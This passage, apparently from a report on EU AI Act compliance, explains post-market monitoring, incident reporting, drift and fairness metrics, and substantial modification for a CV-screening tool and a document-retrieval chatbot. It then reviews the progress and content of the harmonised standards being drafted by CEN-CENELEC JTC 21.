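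Article 26(5) requires the employer, as deployer, to monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and stop using the tool. If the instructions don't state an expected selection rate or error rate, the employer has nothing to compare its own figures with.

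The provider has the main duty to analyse performance, but the employer holds most of the data. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", which does not oblige them to hand everything over. A provider that wants weekly figures from 50 employers will need to require them in its contracts.

The Omnibus did not postpone the monitoring requirement in Article 72. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, it has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in products under Annex I. But like the right to an explanation, it covers few systems until the rules that make a system high-risk take effect. The exemption for older models also covers monitoring, so the Act would not require anyone to check an exempt CV-screening tool for drift.

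### Reports of serious incidents

If monitoring reveals a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for critical infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means one that harms people in several member states.

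Discrimination by a hiring tool belongs in the last category. Unlike the other three, this category does not contain the word "serious", so on its wording a single unlawful rejection could require a report. But it is hard to know whether a rejection was unlawful. A gap between selection rates of 38% and 24% may be justified, and a court might take years to decide, while the provider has 15 days to report. A cautious company would report a gap it could not explain, but another could argue that it knew only of a statistical difference, not an infringement.

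The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents, along with a reporting template, in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still refer to a draft in *MARLA* (September 2026), which has a co-author at the AI Office.

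Banks already report computer failures under financial law. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the only incidents in financial services that must also be reported under the AI Act are those involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. These are also the hardest incidents for a bank to recognise.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on normally reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. A language-model developer that sold its own CV-screening tool would report this way.

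### Drift in inputs and outputs

The easiest things to monitor are the applications that come in and the scores that go out, because the software can record both immediately. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current distribution of some feature with an earlier one. The engineer divides the feature into bands and adds up, over all bands:

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

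Here *e* is the band's share at the time of the assessment, *a* is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the CV-screening tool begins to receive more applications from people with little experience:

| Relevant experience | Share at assessment (*e*) | Share now (*a*) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 30% | 45% | 0.0608 |
| 2 to 5 years | 50% | 40% | 0.0223 |
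| Over 5 years | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0975 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means that the population is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 indicates a moderate shift, and anything higher indicates a major one. These cut-offs come from consumer credit, where lenders used the index to check whether new borrowers still resembled those whose records they had used to build a scoring formula. They are rules of thumb with no legal standing under discrimination law or the AI Act. In the example, the share of beginners has risen by half, yet the population still counts as stable.

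The index also depends on how many applications the employer receives. When nothing has changed and the original sample was very large, chance alone produces an average value of about (number of bands − 1) ÷ (number of current applications). With ten bands and 100 applications a week, the average is 0.09, and the index will exceed 0.1 in about a third of weeks. With 10,000 applications a week, the average is 0.0009. An alarm set at 0.1 would therefore go off so often at a small employer that the employer would soon learn to ignore it, while at a large employer it would go off only after a very big change.

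For fairness, a more serious weakness is that a change affecting only a small group barely alters the overall figures. Suppose the tool selects 30% of applicants in every group, and an update to the CV reader then makes it reject everyone from a minority that makes up 5% of applicants. The overall selection rate falls from 30% to 28.5%, which gives a PSI of about 0.001, a hundredth of the lowest cut-off, although nobody in the minority can now get an interview through the tool. The provider would notice only by calculating the figures for each group separately.

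A stable index also doesn't show that the tool still works. If the job starts to require different skills, the same kinds of people may apply and receive the same scores as before, but the scores will identify the wrong applicants. Detecting this requires comparing the scores with outcomes.

### Error rates by group

Before release, the provider tests the tool on applications that recruiters have already labelled, but live applications have no labels. If "suitable" means doing well in the job, the employer may not learn whether an applicant was suitable until a year after hiring them. By then the provider may have replaced the model several times, so it would be measuring the errors of a version no longer in use.

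The employer does not learn whether the people it rejected were suitable. In the earlier example, the tool selected 80 of the 100 suitable applicants in group B and rejected the other 20, along with 360 unsuitable people. Recruiters would have to read all 380 rejected applications to find those 20. If they read a random 50, they would find two or three suitable people on average.

If the tool deteriorates and misses 40 of the 100 suitable people while still selecting 40 unsuitable ones, a sample of 50 rejected applications would contain five suitable people on average. But more than one in ten such samples from the original tool would also contain five or more, so a single sample can't reliably distinguish the two tools, even though the deteriorated one misses twice as many suitable people. Recruiters could read more applications, which would take up time that the employer bought the tool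 to save, or combine several months of samples, which would delay the discovery.

Many employers also do not record which group an applicant belongs to. Article 4a allows them to use sensitive data for this but does not require it, and the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) does not mention group membership. A provider's dashboard for showing separate figures for each ethnic group may therefore have no data to display.

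Selection rates are easier to monitor than error rates because they require data on group membership but not on outcomes. A provider will therefore tend to monitor demographic parity after release, even if it used equal opportunity as its release criterion. This is somewhat reasonable, since an applicant would use selection rates to raise a presumption of discrimination. But a change in the selection rate could reflect a different mix of applicants, so the provider would still need outcome data to find the cause.

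Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. The Dutch student whose exam software failed to recognise her face noticed at once. A rejected job applicant rarely has such a clear sign of a problem, so an absence of complaints is poor evidence that the tool is fair. Applicants who do complain will usually go to the employer. The provider should therefore ask employers to pass complaints on, and should try to reproduce each one. If an applicant says that the tool overlooked a Portuguese degree, an engineer can run 20 CVs with Portuguese degrees through it the same day.

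### How often an alarm is false

Suppose the provider compares the selection rates of two groups every week and sets the alarm so that an unchanged tool triggers it 5% of the time. Over a year of 52 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93, or 93%

The provider should expect an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, or about 16 if it runs a separate test for each of the six characteristics that EU law protects in employment. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and staff may become less thorough after repeatedly finding nothing.

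A stricter rule causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. The table compares three rules, assuming a lasting change in the tool that the 5% test would detect in half of all weeks.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Probability of a false alarm within a year | Average time to detect the real change |
|---|---|---|
| One result beyond the 5% limit | 93% | 2 weeks |
| Two such results in consecutive weeks | 11% | 6 weeks |
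| One result beyond a 0.1% limit | 5% | 11 weeks |

During the extra weeks, the tool keeps rejecting people it should have selected. If an employer fills most of its vacancies in one month, a rule that takes 11 weeks may give no warning until the hiring season is over. For steady hiring, the second rule looks like a reasonable compromise. The provider could also use the first rule to start a simple automatic check and the second to start a full investigation. Article 72 permits any of these, as long as the effort is proportionate.

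### How many answers to review

For systems that generate text, monitoring often means having a person read a sample of live answers. The advisory chatbot in the Governance-as-Code study gave 12,000 answers a day, and staff reviewed 50 of them. Paul and Nandy judged this "far short" of what a team would need to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. They do not report the sample size their framework calculated, and this detection target can be read in at least two ways.

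The team might want a 95% probability of finding at least one bad answer if 5% of all answers are bad. The probability that a sample of *n* answers contains no bad ones is 0.95 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so the team needs 59 reviews. With 50, it would have a 92% chance of finding a bad answer.

Alternatively, the team may want to estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points. The usual formula is:

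*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.05²

where *p* is the true share. The result is largest when *p* is 50%, and then the team needs 385 reviews. If it already knows that the share is close to 5%, 73 are enough.

"Far short" is therefore fair only if the team needs the cautious estimate of 385 every day. If it combined its daily samples, it would have 400 reviews after eight days. The 0.4% review rate emphasised in the finding matters very little, because a chatbot with a million answers a day would need practically the same 59 or 385 reviews.

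These samples are too small to catch rare but dangerous errors reliably. If one answer in 1,000 contained harmful advice, the chatbot would give 12 such answers a day, and the team would have to review about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one. For these errors, it makes more sense to have software flag answers on risky subjects for review than to sample at random. All these calculations also assume that reviewers recognise a bad answer, which is doubtful if it is fluent and they have two minutes to read it.

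### The chatbot that changed without a new model

The same chatbot looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents, which the company rebuilt three times in six weeks without reassessing the system. Using a fixed set of 500 questions, Paul and Nandy found that the share of answers containing invented information rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over that period, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

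The daily reviews could have revealed this if live answers had the same error rates as the test questions. A sample of 50 would have contained 1.6 bad answers on average before the rebuilds and 3.6 afterwards. The difference is hard to see on any one day, but 30 days of samples would have contained roughly 48 bad answers before the rebuilds and 107 afterwards.

Article 43(4) required the company to carry out a new conformity assessment if the rebuilds were a substantial modification. Paul and Nandy assume that a rebuild does not qualify, because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Elsewhere they say only that such changes do not clearly meet the threshold.

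The definition in Article 3(23) covers unplanned changes to the system that affect compliance or alter its intended purpose, and it doesn't mention weights. The document collection is part of the chatbot, and Schnurr lists additional data sources and revised prompts among the changes that could affect compliance.

Under this definition, whether the chatbot's rebuilds were a substantial modification depends on whether the provider had planned them and whether they affected compliance. The provider may well have written in its technical file that it would update the documents regularly, but that does not mean it had assessed a system that makes twice as many errors. If the instructions for use declared an error rate of 3%, they were now wrong, and the provider would struggle to argue that nothing relevant to Articles 13 and 15 had changed. It would have a much better case if they declared "below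 10%". On the facts that Paul and Nandy report, the rebuilds could well have been a substantial modification, even though the weights did not change.

Even if they were not, the company could not ignore the errors, because its duties under Articles 9 and 72 would still apply. Besides a new conformity assessment, there are other, less formal consequences.

### When a change requires a new assessment

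The Act allows providers to plan for changes. Under Recital 128, in the copy published by the German data protection firm DATUREX, changes in a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined and assessed them beforehand. A provider that retrains its model in-house can also plan its changes, because the definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes in general. The plan for the CV-screening tool could provide for retraining every quarter on the last 12 months of applications, as long as the tool selects at least 78% of suitable applicants in each group and the gap between groups stays below five points. A new version within those limits would be a planned change, while one outside them would need closer review and perhaps a new assessment.

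Such a plan also helps engineers, because they can answer a legal question with a check before each release. But the provider sets the limits, and wider limits mean fewer assessments, which is why Schnurr describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice. An inspector could object that if a plan allows anything from 60% to 95%, the versions at the lower end have not really been assessed.

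Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Unless the first assessment anticipated these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

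| Change | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses the tool for all jobs instead of entry-level ones | The provider assessed it for entry-level jobs | The tool still ranks external applicants, with the same data and functions |
| The employer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Performance may shift between groups | The data are of the same kind, and the provider may have planned for retraining |
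| The employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different people get interviews | The provider built these settings for employers to use |
| The provider replaces the underlying language model | Accuracy changes significantly | The first assessment may have covered such upgrades |

The first three changes are risky for the employer, because a deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. An HR manager who changes a setting could in theory make the company responsible for the technical file, risk management and the conformity assessment. The original provider can reduce this risk by testing the range of settings and blocking any it has not assessed.

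A new assessment is less burdensome than it may sound. Schnurr cites the Commission's Blue Guide on EU product rules, which says a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. For most Annex III systems, the provider also carries out the assessment itself. This makes it easier for the provider to admit that a change was substantial, but it also means that no outsider will notice if the provider decides it was not.

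The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that they include lists of changes that do and do not qualify, as existing guidance on medical devices does, and numerical thresholds where feasible. CERRE's members, who include Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Predictable rules would benefit large providers and everyone else who has to apply them, and the suggestion has merit regardless of the members' involvement.

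Older models are exempt from the high-risk rules until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", wording that differs from the definition of substantial modification. A document rebuild might affect compliance without changing anything an engineer would call the design. If the two tests do differ, an exempt chatbot's error rate could double after such a rebuild without ending the exemption.

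### Continuous auditing

Paul and Nandy's answer is to reassess the system after particular events, without waiting for a legal verdict on each change. Their framework watches for five signals:

- a shift in the distribution of the outputs over the past 24 hours, using a close relative of the PSI
- a change in the document collection
- a change in the prompt templates
- a change in the adapters, small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour
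- a new capability, for which the framework tests once a month

The response to a signal depends on its tier. A lowest-tier signal triggers an automated robustness test within four hours, a middle-tier signal also triggers a manual risk review within 48 hours, and a new capability triggers a full conformity reassessment.

The software detects changes to the document collection by comparing digital fingerprints. This would have caught the chatbot's first rebuild, but a fingerprint changes completely whether someone corrects a spelling mistake or replaces half the documents. The team can therefore use it to decide when to test, but only the test can show whether the change did any harm. The 500 questions that revealed the chatbot's errors are suitable for this test, provided someone updates the expected answers when the documents change for good reason.

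The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published a technical specification for this general approach, TS 104 008 (2026), on continuous auditing-based conformity assessment. Continuous auditing means repeatedly gathering evidence about a running system and comparing it with set criteria, rather than relying on a single inspection before sale. But the specification is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. Paul and Nandy add that it defines no triggers specific to language models, so the chatbot's owner could not have used it to decide whether a rebuilt document collection called for a new assessment.

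## The harmonised standards: procedure, content and progress

A specification such as ETSI's can help a provider organise its checks, but a harmonised standard would also protect the provider legally. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards for the AI Act. By early December 2026, only the standard on quality management had taken legal effect, so providers still had no harmonised standard on data, bias or transparency.

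### From request to legal effect

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements that the standards should cover. It made its first request on AI in May 2023, before the Act was final. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (C(2025) 3871), follows the Act's final text. It covers ten areas: risk management, data sets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

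JTC 21 then writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the standards.

A finished draft, whose number begins with "prEN", goes to public enquiry. The national standards bodies of 34 countries collect comments and vote. The draft passes if enough countries support it and those countries represent enough of the total population. JTC 21 normally revises the text after the enquiry, and the national bodies vote again before CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard (EN).

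After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption of conformity begins only with that citation, so publication alone does not change a provider's legal position.

### What the presumption covers

If an inspector doubts that the CV-screening tool's logs are good enough, a provider that designed them by its own method has to demonstrate that they meet Article 12. If the provider followed a cited standard on logging, the inspector must presume that the logs comply unless the inspector can prove otherwise. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof to public authorities.

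Each standard written for citation has an Annex ZA, a table that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity only for the articles in this table, and loses the presumption altogether if the Commission removes the standard from the Official Journal. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination even if the provider followed the standard.

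On the Annex I route, cited standards can also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment, but only if they cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The only standard cited so far covers far less than that.

### The missed deadlines

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of significant delays. The 2025 request gave them until 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, and they missed that date too.

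In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures, set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. A draft that passed its enquiry could skip the final vote. The boards hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

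Skipping the final vote saves time because JTC 21 leaves the enquiry comments for the next version. The draft on quality management received 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). That draft failed its enquiry in January 2026, both by number of countries and by population, so the committee had to work through the comments before publication. A draft that narrowly passed could reach providers with just as many comments unresolved.

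CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. There is a case for it, because the high-risk rules have a start date and providers can plan better with an imperfect standard than with none. But a company that builds its pipeline around the first version may have to rebuild it for the next version.

The new target has also slipped. The table below combines an official list from Luxembourg (Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026), catalogue entries from iTeh Standards (*AI Risk Management*) and CEN (*AI trustworthiness framework*), and a project page from DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table leaves out cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

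| Standard | Subject | Main articles | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry began in May 2026; publication planned for March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry began in May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development in July 2026 |
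| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10(2)(f) and (g) | Draft for comment planned for November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data sets | 10 | In development in July 2026 |

National bodies did not all run their enquiries at the same time. For the risk management draft, the Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a comment period of 15 May to 14 July. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which offers the draft in German as well as English, gives 11 September to 11 November.

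The planned publication dates for the risk management and logging standards also fall after 28 February 2027, when the Commission's request expires. Unless these drafts skip the final vote and are published earlier, the Commission will probably have to extend the request, as it did when it replaced the first one.

### What the Commission asked for

Engineers would welcome the general part of the request's annex, which requires the standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. The parts on individual subjects are much shorter. They require the standards to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 10 on data sets, and to do the same for Article 13 on transparency. The annex never mentions bias and covers it only by referring to Article 10. The Commission has therefore given the committee the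 same phrases, such as "sufficiently representative", that the Act left open.

The annex covers accuracy in more detail. The standards must require providers to choose and declare their metrics and levels, and to measure them reliably, taking into account the risks to people. Where justified, the standards must also establish metrics for particular kinds of system and measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels". This is the closest the request comes to requiring numbers, but the annex does not specify who should define the levels.

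Other parts of the request also lead the committee towards specifying procedures. The standards apply to all high-risk uses, from exam grading to border control. They cannot cover every purpose, so the European Commission wants them to include at least a range of technical options that a provider can assess for its own system. The request also allows standards for particular sectors, but no project on Luxembourg's list is specific to hiring. JTC 21 therefore does not appear to be deciding how many good applicants a CV-screening tool may overlook.

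### EN 18286, the first cited standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission cited it three months later through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard may change a lot for a company that has no written procedures, but it changes much less for an engineer who needs a fairness threshold, despite the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "This standard changes everything".

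A quality management system is a company's documented processes and responsibilities for ensuring that its products meet the requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286, describes what such a system involves, although JTC 21 revised the text before publication. According to Annex ZA of the draft, the standard covers the requirements for a quality management system (Article 17(1)), a technical file (Article 11(1), first sentence) and monitoring (Article 72). The annex does not list Article 10 or Article 13, so following EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption that its data are representative or its instructions are clear.

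Even for Article 17, the draft covers risk management only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9, for which there is no finished standard. The Commission had also asked for full coverage of Article 11, particularly in this standard. The draft lists only the first sentence of that article as covered, so there is still no standard for the contents of the technical file.

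Several clauses directly affect the release pipeline. The provider must translate legal requirements into explicit features that developers can use. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, verifiable and free of conflicts with each other. The last condition is difficult to meet for fairness because, when base rates differ, no useful tool can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds exactly. A provider that specified both would breach this clause. It has to drop one or allow a tolerance wide enough for both, and the standard gives no guidance on which to choose.

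Test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. Some teams in the Amadeus study measured their systems' performance without defining an acceptable result, which would not meet this requirement. But the clause lets the provider choose the limit and does not mention sample size, so even the unreliable five-point gate described earlier could comply.

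The draft treats monitoring similarly. The provider must define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. A breach may be a single event, several events within a set period, a gradual shift or a result outside a tolerance. For the CV-screening tool, examples are a batch of applications it failed to read, ten complaints in a month, a selection gap that widens throughout a quarter, or a gap above 15 points. If the provider cannot monitor the tool without the employer's help, it must put suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions where necessary to reduce risk, so the employer would at least know which figures to collect.

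The draft also gives the example of a system to recruit or manage staff. It says that consulting workers and their representatives during development is "essential", so that the provider knows which effects to investigate. However, the clause this example illustrates uses "should", which marks a recommendation in standards, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement, so a provider could skip the consultation and still conform.

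### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute

Some companies will already have a system based on ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, but following this standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

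ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own policies and objectives, whereas the draft of EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. From a company's own point of view, an unfair rejection is a serious risk mainly if the applicant might complain, but under the Act the harm to the applicant is what matters, even if the applicant never finds out.

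CEN and CENELEC have also considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and held an enquiry on it until 12 February 2026. Adoption could confuse buyers, because an "EN" prefix does not make a standard harmonised. ETUC notes that nobody intends to harmonise ISO/IEC 42001 under the AI Act.

A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 has done some of the work needed to meet EN 18286. The draft of EN 18286 adapts several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001 and copies one, on documenting failures, word for word. The draft's comparison table shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the chapter on operation, which covers changes, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The company would have to add these.

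### Risk management without risk levels

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but according to its scope the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The contents page in iTeh Standards' preview outlines the process. Management adopts a policy for setting the criteria. The provider then sets criteria for each remaining risk and for all of them together, identifies hazards, estimates the risks, compares them with the criteria, introduces safety measures and tests the result. The provider repeats the comparison using information from actual use.

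The definitions narrow the provider's freedom somewhat. Harm includes interference with a fundamental right, whether or not the person notices or suffers any loss. If the CV-screening tool marks someone down because of their ethnic origin, the provider has to count this as harm even if the person still gets an interview. The draft also treats people as vulnerable if their livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions, and it mentions job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability, so the provider of a hiring tool could hardly leave unemployed applicants out of its analysis.

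The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". This is a difficult test for a software company to apply. One annex gives guidance on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, another covers the evidence for those criteria, and the draft recommends consultation. By following this guidance, a provider could learn that applicants object to any penalty for parental leave, but it is unlikely to learn whether society accepts a gap of five percentage points in selection rates but not one of six.

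ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the draft AI standard borrows a definition from it. But manufacturers of riskier medical devices have to submit their work to a notified body, and they can draw on decades of clinical experience. The maker of a CV-screening tool assesses itself against its own criteria and has much less experience to draw on.

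### Bias and data sets

One JTC 21 working group is writing both standards for Article 10. Its convenor, the computer scientist James Davenport, presented outlines of both in June 2025. According to *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), the data set standard, prEN 18284, then had chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and the use of data sets. Annotations include labels such as the recruiters' decisions. Giving them a separate chapter makes sense because wrong labels did more damage than missing groups in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues.

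The scope of prEN 18284, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, includes "metrics and methodology" for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. If the final text provides these, an engineer will have a quantity and a method of measuring it, which are two of the five things needed for a check. The scope mentions no pass marks. The provider of the CV-screening tool would learn how to compare the share of women in its archive with a reference population, but would probably still have to choose the population and decide how close the match should be.

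The outline of the bias standard, prEN 18283, covers where bias arises, then how to manage it, assess it, reduce it and limit its effects. Two months before the Commission's deadline, the section on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed", which suggests that the committee had not yet agreed on the part an engineer needs most. The text has probably improved since then. Experts reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026, and ETUC reported a plan to submit them to the Commission by 15 June.

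The bias standard covers bias caused by the design of the algorithm as well as bias in data sets, in line with the broader reading of Article 10 by Punzi and colleagues. A standard cannot settle what the Act means, but a provider that followed this one would have to check both the model and its data for bias.

The scope's description of bias as "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" is more troubling. Suppose the provider designs its tool to reward unbroken employment, and employers want exactly that. The tool will disadvantage women who took parental leave, yet it works as specified. The scope adds that it applies in the context of the AI Act, and Article 10(2)(f) covers biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination whether or not the provider wants them. The law would prevail in a dispute. But an engineer who relied on the scope alone might look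 only for accidental biases and miss one that the specification itself created.

The standards also will not cover when a provider may use sensitive data to test for bias. Davenport gave two reasons for leaving out the conditions, then in Article 10(5) and now in Article 4a: they attach to a permission, not a requirement, and the committee had too little earlier work and expertise to rely on. One of the slides includes the question of how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary". A team will therefore have to look outside the standards to find out whether it may keep applicants' ethnicity in its test set for several years.

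The link between the two standards could also cause a legal problem. Under the plan in draft EN 18286, the data set standard refers to the bias standard for the duties in Article 10(2)(f) and (g), and the bias standard is only a supporting document with no Annex ZA of its own. But under the Commission's request, a standard must not be presented as covering legal requirements that another standard addresses. Unless JTC 21 words the link carefully or changes the plan, a provider could follow both standards and still have no presumption of conformity for its bias checks.

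Timing is also a problem. EN 18286 took about five and a half months from the end of its enquiry to adoption, and another three to citation. If the bias draft has a three-month enquiry from November 2026 and then moves at the same speed, the Commission could cite it in the autumn of 2027, a few weeks before the rules for Annex III systems apply. If it takes a year from enquiry to publication, as the catalogue expects for the logging draft, the citation will come in early 2028. The data set standard may be further behind, since its project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, still had a placeholder instead of a number in August 2026.

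In the meantime, a provider can use ISO/IEC TS 12791, a published technical specification on unwanted bias that CEN and CENELEC have adopted. It covers systems that sort people into classes or predict a value, so it suits a tool that scores applicants. Its contents page lists acceptance criteria under the first stage of a project, before any design work (ISO/IEC, 2024). However, the specification gives no presumption of conformity, and *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, emphasises that it is not a standard.

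### Logging, transparency and human oversight

Sources differ on what each part of prEN 18229 contains. In February 2026, ETUC described two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. In March, ISS's Serbian catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3. The Part 1 that went to enquiry in May covers logging alone. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2, and Luxembourg's July list has human oversight as Part 3.

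These entries look like successive stages of a reorganisation, so the July list is probably the best guide. Accuracy and robustness have no obvious place on it, because none of its major projects is a general standard on either. One project covers accuracy in computer vision, but that would not help a provider whose software reads CVs.

The draft on logging would help an engineer more than Article 12 does. It groups the events to log by purpose: recognising dangerous situations, detecting possible substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring and supporting the deployer's. Its examples include changes in prediction accuracy and in data quality. It also explains that traceability under Article 12 means an authority or the provider should be able to determine from the logs whether the system running was the version sold and was operating within its intended purpose. For the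 CV-screening tool, this means recording at least the model version, the input and the score, and a release gate can check that all three are recorded.

If a harm would be irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to arrange for the logs to last until someone can identify the harm and its cause. This could help an applicant who starts a legal challenge after the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. But the provider first has to classify a lost job opportunity as irreversible, and it could argue that the applicant can apply elsewhere.

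A provider cannot use the logging draft, Part 1 of prEN 18229, alone. Some of its requirements depend on EN 18286, on the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 and on the risk management draft. The risk management draft in turn depends on the logging draft, which it cites by an old title that included transparency and human oversight. The Commission's request tells the committee to avoid chains of references, but these two drafts depend on each other. The references also add to providers' costs, because standards bodies sell these documents. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft.

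The public description of the transparency part gives little detail. It lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, but does not specify whether providers will have to test their instructions on real users, for example by checking how many recruiters notice a planted fault. Requiring such a test would serve the purpose of Article 13 better than adding another list of headings.

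### Numbers, or a procedure for choosing them?

The standards' scopes and outlines suggest that they will mostly give providers a procedure to follow. Some will also include measurement methods, but nothing published so far sets a level of accuracy, fairness or risk that a high-risk system must meet. The table shows what this means for the CV-screening tool, assuming the drafts keep their present scope.

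| Step in the pipeline | What the provider could take from the standards | What it would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement | Rules for making it explicit, verifiable and free of conflicts (EN 18286) | Which fairness measure to use |
| Check the data | Metrics for representativeness, completeness and correctness (prEN 18284) | The reference population and the tolerance |
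| Check for bias | A process for assessing bias and, probably, a set of measures (prEN 18283) | Which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow |
| Set the release gate | A duty to put acceptance limits and test conditions in writing (EN 18286) | The limit, the sample size and what to do if the result is uncertain |
| Accept the remaining risk | Steps for setting and justifying criteria (prEN 18228) | The acceptable level |
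| Keep logs | Types of event and a rule on storage (prEN 18229-1) | How much detail to record and which harms are irreversible |
| Set the alarm after release | Kinds of breach to define (EN 18286) | The number that triggers it |

An engineer could build most of the second column into a pipeline. It could block any test that has no written limit, calculate the standard metrics, and store each result with its justification. If many providers used the same metrics, employers could compare products more easily.

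The standards are most likely to provide ready-made measurements for narrow technical tasks. The draft standard ISO/IEC 23282 covers evaluation methods for software that processes language, and ETUC reports that the draft includes requirements on how to calculate the metrics. The provider could use it to measure how well its CV reader extracts degrees and job titles. It could then compare the results for Dutch and Portuguese CVs, but would have to decide for itself how large a difference to accept.

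A procedure can still improve decisions. A provider that has to name the person responsible, state its criteria in advance and produce evidence for them will find it harder to defend a carelessly chosen limit. An inspector can also ask more precise questions than whether accuracy is "appropriate".

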